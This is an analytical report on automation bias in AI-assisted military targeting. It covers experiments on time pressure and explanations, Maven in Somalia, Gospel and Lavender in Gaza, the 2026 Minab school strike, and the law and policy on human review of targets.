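Claims that people defer more to machines under pressure often rest on older research. For example, Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites a 2010 review for the claim that this tendency grows in the high-pressure situations typical of war. Most experiments that vary the time available involve civilians doing work other than military command, so they are better evidence of whether time pressure raises or lowers deference in a headquarters than of how much.

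Swaroop and colleagues asked 316 people online to choose medicines for fictional sick aliens by following a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it. Half worked with on-screen timers that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

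| Without timers and with timers | No AI | AI advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle | 86 and 44 | 76 and 41 | 79 and 55 |
| Average score | 66% and 51% | 77% and 74% | 79% and 76% |
| Agreement with wrong or second-best advice | none given | 41% and 59% | 36% and 44% |

Time pressure raised agreement with flawed recommendations by 18 percentage points when the advice came first, but by only eight points among people who had answered before seeing it. However, time pressure lowered their average score by only three points with the AI, compared with 15 points without it. A staff short of time may therefore make better decisions with a fallible tool than without one, while catching fewer of the tool's errors.

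In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same 159 people. Participants who had worked under time pressure kept much of their faster pace after the timers were removed. If targeting staff behave the same way, an hour of urgent work on mobile launchers could also lead them to rush later checks of buildings, even though buildings don't move.

The effect of time pressure depends on when it comes. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the advice and could reconsider. Having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Both results fit the idea that people in a hurry keep whichever answer they already have in mind, whether it came from them or from the machine.

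The results for face matching are less clear. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether both photos showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that they knew to be 92.3% accurate. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and in 14.8% after a ten-second view.

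When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 44% after the two-second view and by 31% after the ten-second view. The difference between the two views was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time. Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more. They switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of the trials in which they had guessed at first, compared with 7% of those in which they had felt certain.

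People also rejected plenty of good advice. With the system's help, their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but they would have reached 92.3% by agreeing with it every time. In this task, a human check made the result worse on average, which counts against the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer. However, these participants had only the photos, which had disappeared, while a reviewer in targeting may have information that the software lacks.

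Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on machine advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathology, average reliance on AI advice, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that time pressure increased dependence on an aid that was 85% reliable. The task was fairly easy, and people were more accurate without the aid, so they had good reason not to depend on it.

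The closest test to military work, Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used a simulation of uncrewed vehicles. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a vehicle recommended for a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and caught fewer of its errors. On balance, these experiments support the concern about short deadlines. The support is strongest where people find the task difficult and see the advice before forming their own view.

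### Explanations, confidence labels and training

Developers often propose showing people explanations to keep them from trusting a machine blindly. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 simulated missions. An aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had calculated its recommendation, so participants could see whether it had missed a relevant factor, such as rain on the vehicle's route.

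Among students who saw no confidence labels, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, a medium to large effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.70). Rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. Over 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, students given explanations would therefore make almost five more correct decisions, but they would still accept about seven of those 25. They also decided faster and trusted the aid more than students without explanations.

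This result helps interpret the Israeli experiments, in which more information closed the gap between human and machine advice. Explanations seem to reduce algorithm aversion more reliably than automation bias. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, explanations made people less likely to reject good advice from a less reliable aid and better at catching its errors, but did not stop them from accepting bad advice from a highly reliable one.

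Explaining a machine's advice can make people less likely to check it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could use a calculator to verify an aid's recommendation, but at a financial penalty. When more money was at stake, they verified more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. When the advice came with an explanation, they used the calculator less but were no more accurate. An officer who reads a plausible explanation of why a building is a command post may similarly feel less need to open the original report.

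In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, confidence labels changed how readily students accepted advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers told half of the students whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant that it was right 90% or 60% of the time. Without explanations, students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 62% when it was highly confident. They also accepted more of the correct advice when confidence was high. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. They therefore give the least protection against a convincing decoy, to which the software can assign high confidence.

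Pilots seem to have gained more from such information. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter on decisions about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

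Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's has better support as protection against bad advice. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, this cut agreement with flawed recommendations under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle, an increase of about a third. In a separate analysis of hard puzzles, it raised the scores of people who tended to over-rely on the AI from 55% to 70%. Others gained little, so a headquarters might get more from it by identifying the reviewers who agree too readily. That tendency was fairly stable during a session, but personality tests predicted it poorly.

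There is less evidence for training. The West Point results are compatible with a benefit, but there was no comparison group of similar cadets who went without the training. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* examines a narrower method, in which participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. To give such feedback, an instructor has to know when the advice was wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues could tell each student after every mission whether the aid's advice and the student's decision had been right. A targeting staff may wait weeks to learn what a strike hit, and may never find out whether a target it rejected was real.

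## Somalia, Gaza and Iran: AI-assisted targeting in practice

Real strikes are harder to study than experiments, in which researchers decide when the machine's advice is wrong and record what people do with it. After a strike, outsiders seldom know whether software proposed the target, how long anyone looked at it, or what a longer look would have found. Reporters and investigators have come closest to answering these questions for US strikes in Somalia, Israel's war in Gaza and one US strike on the Iranian town of Minab.

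### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, Project Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. It then only marked objects such as people and vehicles in drone video. Analysts still had to work out who the people were, and a commander had to approve any strike. Shabibi reports that developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

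*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The joint analysis by the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars uses Airwars' records of strikes that local or other sources attributed to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

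| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but the statistical evidence for a rise in risk is weak. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

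Maven may have caused the larger number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. If so, looking only at deaths per strike would miss part of the software's effect.

But the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the designation had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the toll per strike without any new software.

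Shabibi's comparison cannot separate these causes. Its "before" period combines about 15 months of strict rules with nine months of looser ones. Its "after" period includes the time when special operators had disconnected Maven because they found it useless. Comparing only the last nine months before Maven with the months after it would hold the looser rules constant, but would leave few strikes to compare. A much better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could do this, because it keeps secret which strikes the software aided.

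Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. The narrower claim in the analysis is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, although looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published statement contains no casualty data.

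Investigations of single strikes can reveal more than totals. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry which acknowledged that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child. It is not publicly known whether Maven played any part.

Maven's role is clearer in a strike in Syria in October 2019, which Shabibi describes using Manson's reporting. While US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

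If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then wrongly treated as hostile. A detector with better recall would not have prevented that mistake. It would find more vehicles that human observers miss, and during a raid somebody has to judge each one within minutes.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used software that is more directly involved in choosing whom and what to strike. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. Much of what is publicly known about both comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed current and former intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call.

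In a statement on its website in late 2023, the Israeli military confirmed that Gospel exists and said that the system extracts intelligence automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation. The stated goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. That could happen because the software improves or because analysts stop disagreeing with it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

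*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

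Before the war, the officers said, the military had tracked and bombed individuals in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after lengthy verification. About two weeks into the war, it approved Lavender's lists for general use, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no ties to an armed group. The check also measured only how often the software agreed with the staff's own judgement of who belonged to such a group, and the staff could have been wrong.

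One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. The check was mainly meant to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women. It can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man who was marked because he shares a fighter's name or has inherited a fighter's old phone.

The number of targets did not require such haste. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have needed 26 days. The war went on for many months, so the military had time for this, especially as it struck many of the targets at home. The officers instead described constant pressure from above to supply more targets.

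The Israeli military disputed the account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts of how targets were checked could be accurate, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. The accounts conflict directly only on whether the software predicts that someone is an operative. If it scores people in the way the officers described, it does make that prediction.

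Six officers gave broadly consistent accounts, and the military confirmed that a database exists. However, all six spoke to the same journalist, and no outsider has examined the system's records. The 20-second figure is one person's recollection, not an average, so it does not show how many strikes followed a check that short.

It is clearer who decided how much error to accept. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch reviewed the published reporting in *Questions and Answers* and wrote that Israeli officers set the score above which someone could become a target.

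A hypothetical example shows how much the cutoff score matters. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, and 90% of them are fighters. Lowering the cutoff to 80 adds another 1,000 people, of whom 60% are fighters. The list doubles, but the number of non-fighters on it rises from 100 to 500, with no change to the software. The officer who lowers the cutoff makes a decision that affects all 500, while the analyst, who has 20 seconds to check each name, sees them one at a time and may not know that the cutoff has changed.

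The main rival explanation for the deaths in Gaza is that commanders chose to accept far more civilian harm than in earlier wars. Abraham's sources said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter Lavender had marked. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The Gaza health ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinian deaths in the first six weeks, when the military reportedly relied on Lavender most.

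Neither a longer identity check nor a perfect version of Lavender would have saved the relatives killed with a correctly identified fighter. The permissive rules on civilian deaths therefore probably explain a large part of the toll. But the software also gave officers many more targets to apply those rules to. A staff that identified 50 people a year by hand could not have found enough targets to bomb thousands of homes in a few weeks, however many civilian deaths commanders accepted. To separate the two effects, an investigator would need a list of strikes showing who or what first proposed each target, the target's score, the score threshold in force that day, the time spent on the check, and the expected and actual deaths. If such records exist, the Israeli military has not released them.

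### From a naval base to a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, American missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Much more is known about the history of this target than about any single target in Gaza or Somalia, because satellite images show how the site changed and many officials have described the records.

The school's land had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated the building from the base by 2016. Nearby watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and reports that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

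In June 2026, Katrina Manson reported that an American intelligence analyst had recorded in 2019 that the site was now a school. The note was in a system with no connection to the official target database, so it never reached military commanders. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (roughly, "They knew all about it", 2026) is a Russian translation of this report. It credits The Wall Street Journal, but the byline and text point to Bloomberg, Manson's employer. Bloomberg's longer investigation in September is therefore probably later work by the same newsroom, not independent confirmation. However, The New York Times had separately reported that an analyst noticed the school years earlier and told one other person.

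| Time | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is part of the naval compound | Military site |
| 2015 to 2016 | A barrier and separate entrances cut it off from the base | No change |
| 2017 to 2018 | Play areas and painted walls are visible from above | No change |
| 2019 | The school is still there | An analyst notes the change in an unconnected system |
| 2019 to early 2026 | The school is still there | Staff review the entry repeatedly but do not correct it |
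| 28 February 2026 | Teachers are sending pupils home | Military site, on the strike list |

Several people should have examined the entry before the strike. According to The Washington Post, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database in which each location has its own number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command. Planners nominate targets from the database, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. Intelligence officers are also expected to check old DIA data against recent imagery, according to The New York Times.

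Reports differ on what the planners thought the school building was. One person told The Washington Post that it was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The New York Times reported that the DIA had coded the building as a military target and that officers at Central Command then created the coordinates. All of these accounts attribute the strike to an intelligence error rather than to missiles missing the base.

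The Washington Post reported that Maven, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, suggested targets for the campaign, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But no public source shows whether Maven proposed this building or merely carried it over from a list planners had made years earlier. A former senior defence official told the newspaper they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a US senator, likewise described the school as part of preselected lists of "verified targets".

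The war had already begun, and teachers were calling parents to collect their children when the missiles hit. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the steps. A second struck the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile hit the area around the prayer room, where staff had taken a group of pupils for protection. Just Security and some news reports count three strikes, not two.

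### Counting the dead at Minab

The published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. They differ partly because the counts were made on different dates, and partly because of confusion about whether a figure covers everyone or only the children.

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | at least 175 | most of them |
| Iranian state media, as The New Arab and CNN report | 182 | 168 |
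| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Manson's June report, in translation | almost 200 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | at least 156 | most of them |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |

The figure of 168 seems to have changed meaning as outlets repeated it. The prosecutor, whom Airwars quotes through the Anadolu news agency, revised the total from 168 to 156, including 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives 168 as the number of children alone and adds 14 teachers.

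Airwars has the best-documented figure because its researchers identified all 157 people by name. Three counts now stand at 156 or 157, but they are not fully independent because Airwars compared its list with the prosecutor's. The higher totals are more likely to be early estimates than evidence of additional victims.

### What the inquiries have found

The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military investigation had concluded by 11 March that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated data. Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran had attacked the school. An Air Force general from outside Central Command then led a fuller inquiry and submitted a report in April. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, and the Pentagon has still not published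 the report.

Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg's September investigation drew on people involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, though its title overstates them. It reports that the officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts, compressed timelines and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) gives a similar list and notes that many details depend on these officials' accounts.

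In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict. The finding covers the Minab strike and a second one in Lamerd, where 22 people died. The mission also concluded that a Tomahawk missile was aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). This fits the American accounts of a wrong target better than the idea that a missile meant for the base went astray, but it does not show that whoever chose the target knew children were inside.

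### Would a slower process have spared the school?

The error depended on the outdated record, since a correct entry would probably have kept the school off the list. People disagree about whether anything else was necessary. Some think the record would have led to the strike regardless of how fast the process moved. Others think compressed timelines and reliance on AI removed a check that would have caught the mistake.

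The best evidence for blaming the record alone comes from the years before the war. Nobody had to prepare 1,000 strikes for a single day in 2021, yet staff reviewed the entry several times after 2019 without correcting it. The official database dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry. Manson's sources said at least two systems that analysts use to annotate images had never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, the data on some targets in low-priority areas was 10 to 20 years old. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA because the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

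Updating such a database is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence began updating several thousand old targets there, and the work took more than a year. If it covered 3,000 targets in 12 months, the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would have taken about four months at the same rate. A few extra hours in the final week would not have allowed a full update. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The same kind of mistake can happen without AI, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

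CNN's reporting from July is the strongest evidence against this reading. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform had automatic alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab, or to "speed things up", according to Harici. If this is accurate, the process included a check that could have stopped the strike, and commanders knowingly skipped it.

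A new check would also have been easy. Satellite analysis by the Associated Press, carried by KTNV, found that features visible from the air could have identified the school as a civilian site before the attack. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that a web search might have been enough. The reviewer would have needed only a recent picture of this building and a few minutes to look at it, not the four months needed to update every target in Iran.

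On the present evidence, obeying the alerts would more likely than not have saved the school, but this conclusion rests on a few anonymous sources. The repeated reviews after 2019 make it less certain, because reviewers had missed the school before. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images that were seven years old. If so, the reviewers may have been checking old data against equally old pictures, and an alert that forced someone to obtain a new image would have been a much better check.

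It is harder to show that the outcome would have been different without AI. A commander can dismiss a database warning with or without Maven. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag Minab. If those people skipped their own check because they expected a warning, they made the kind of omission error that automation bias produces. But the personnel who expected Maven to flag problems may not have included anyone who handled this target.

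Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that looks for such inconsistencies. This shows that a software check was feasible, but it does not prove that anyone had relied on one in February.

AI may have contributed less directly, by making the pace possible. Without software that could assemble and rank targets so quickly, Central Command might have attempted fewer than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours and had more time for each. But a large air force can also strike a long list of targets that people compiled by hand in the months before a war. The command also chose this pace, and leaving this target until the next day would have had very little effect on the campaign.

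The staff cuts that Bloomberg reported offer another explanation besides old data and new software. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. ProPublica reports that the year before, officials had also sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths. One person working a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. Ten people dividing the targets would have had about seven minutes for each one, enough to open a recent image if one was available.

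Everyone who gave these accounts has an interest in where the blame falls. Intelligence officials can blame commanders who ignored warnings, commanders can blame the DIA's data, users of Maven can blame the software, and Palantir can blame the people who supplied the data. Records made before the strike would be much better evidence than interviews conducted afterward.

| Record | Would suggest the strike at any speed | Would suggest a lost check |
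|---|---|---|
| Images that reviewers opened between 2019 and 2026 | Recent ones, in which they still missed the school | Old ones, or none |
| Alerts on the Minab entry | No alert, or a re-check that confirmed the entry | An alert that somebody overrode to save time |
| Old Iranian targets that staff did re-verify | Similar civilian sites stayed on the list | Staff found such sites and removed them |
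| Maven's log of who opened the file | Staff read the underlying reports and accepted them | Staff approved a summary without opening them |

The third record would be the most useful because it comes close to a controlled comparison. If full re-checks removed nine out of ten civilian sites from the list, the missing check at Minab probably mattered. If they removed only one in ten, a slower process would most likely have approved the school too. To separate AI's role from that of time pressure, investigators would also need to know whether staff skipped more checks on targets from Maven than on targets processed without it under the same deadline.

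Some of this evidence may never reach the public. After a notable strike, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this review as of early July. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review, but another source said both could have taken place at once. Central Command, whose officers created the coordinates, has let only a handful of people see what the service members involved told investigators.

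## Rules and procedures that protect the human check

The law also bears on whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the Minab school before the strike. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. If they later learn that it is, they must call the attack off. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites both texts in its analysis of Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence there as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

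### What the law expects of a check

The law sets no minimum time for a human check. Many governments define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A few seconds can be enough to check a launcher that a drone has just filmed firing, but two hours can be too little for a building if the reviewer spends them on a seven-year-old image when a newer one is available.

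Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information that the actual commander had or should have obtained. In the classic case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The judges assessed the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

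An honest mistake is not automatically unlawful, and much depends on what a commander should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that analysts' doubts about the Minab site suggest that commanders should have known of the risk. A possible defence is that the analyst's 2019 note was in a system that never reached them. This defence is stronger for an individual commander than for the armed forces as a whole, which ran both systems and did not connect them.

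A committee's review of NATO's 1999 air campaign, written for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, is a precedent for looking at the whole organisation. The committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. It recommended against investigating the Chinese embassy bombing, partly because the aircrew and senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. The commander's duty is demanding, but a failure spread across several offices seldom leads to a prosecution.

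### When a command creates its own shortage of time

Courts do not appear to have decided whether a command can justify a cursory check by citing a deadline it set itself. One could argue that it can, because feasibility includes military considerations and a fast opening attack can have military value. An officer with 90 seconds per target can use only the information on the screen.

The argument against it starts from the wording of Article 57, which binds the people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. Planners choose the date, the number of targets and the number of reviewers. If the resulting rush counted as an outside circumstance, a command could reduce its own legal duty by speeding up. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that this could happen gradually, as "feasible" and "reasonable" come to mean whatever is possible at the new pace, though they do not think this would release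 armed forces from their obligations.

The argument against accepting a fast pace as an excuse for a cursory check is stronger, though it doesn't apply equally to everyone involved. The officer who had 90 seconds may have acted reasonably even if the general who set the pace did not. A fast pace should excuse a cursory check only if waiting would have lost a military advantage against that target. A launcher preparing to fire meets this condition, and a headquarters whose staff would leave after the first explosions might. For a building on an old naval base, someone would have to explain why the strike could not wait a day.

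### What US policy covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that decision support systems also perform, such as pointing out and prioritising potential targets for an operator. But because the definition concerns weapon systems, the directive clearly applies when a missile battery's own computer ranks the targets, while it is uncertain whether it covers Maven when Maven ranks the same targets and sends one to the battery.

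Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive as excluding software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Bondar and Mande would include some command software, but only if it can act without an operator. On either reading, Maven is outside the directive as long as a person approves each strike. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for revising the directive. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version nearly two weeks later.

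Weapons reviews have a similar gap. Article 36 of the protocol requires governments to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law, and the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory legal reviews of decision support systems as a "means or method of warfare". This makes sense for software that nominates people or buildings for attack, but it would be excessive for every map and database a headquarters uses. Each review covers only one version, and Maven changes constantly, so lawyers would need to specify which updates require a new review.

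*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) records that year's launch of the Political Declaration on military AI, which is broader and expressly counts decision support as a military use of AI. Governments that endorse the declaration commit to conducting legal reviews, using auditable methods and training personnel to avoid automation bias. However, it is not binding, and nobody inspects whether they comply.

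The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed and adoption. Oliverio reports that it calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around what AI can currently do. Such a redesign could improve human checks or remove them. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points to a gap between what AI systems can do and the rules for how people use them. Maven's rapid spread has widened that gap.

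### Laws, bills and UN resolutions

In section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, Congress provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standardised framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. A better-tested model would make fewer errors, but the framework does not cover how long a person must spend on a target.

Several bills from the summer of 2026 focus on weapons. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which followed in July, would prohibit intentional killing by AI-enabled weapons unless a person decides on the strike or meaningfully oversees it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over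 Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Such a rule would probably not have changed the strikes in Iran and Gaza, because they already had a human decision-maker.

The AI controls proposed for the annual defence bill address decision support more directly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, interprets them as a demand to govern the decision support systems that planners used in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules on military AI, but that the House version is less extensive and the rules may not pass. The Washington Sun reported that in early December 2026 Congress was still weighing additions to the bill.

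The UN General Assembly has adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in the military domain. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 addressed its implications for international peace and security. Ukraine, which relies heavily on decision-support software, warned in its submission under that resolution that excessive reliance on AI could lead people to lose control over critical military processes. Resolution 80/58 led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations to governments for those talks.

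### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told its members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Oliverio, she argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation.

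An armed force could check these conditions by recording whether a reviewer can open the original reports, how many minutes the reviewer has, and what happens to a target after the reviewer objects. If reviewers approve every target, or commanders strike targets that reviewers rejected, the approval step provides little control.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission not to concentrate only on how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions apply to Maven as much as to a drone. The hearing produced arguments but no new measurements. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* names experts from universities and non-governmental organisations,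 but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir who could have said how long reviewers take.

### Minimum times and caps on volume

A minimum review time is meant to prevent approvals like those in Gaza that reportedly took 20 seconds. It also limits how many targets a staff can handle. For example, twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts, busy 80% of the time, have a combined 11,520 minutes a day for reviews.

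| Minimum time per target | Most targets per day with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers needed for 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,304 | 9 | 44 |
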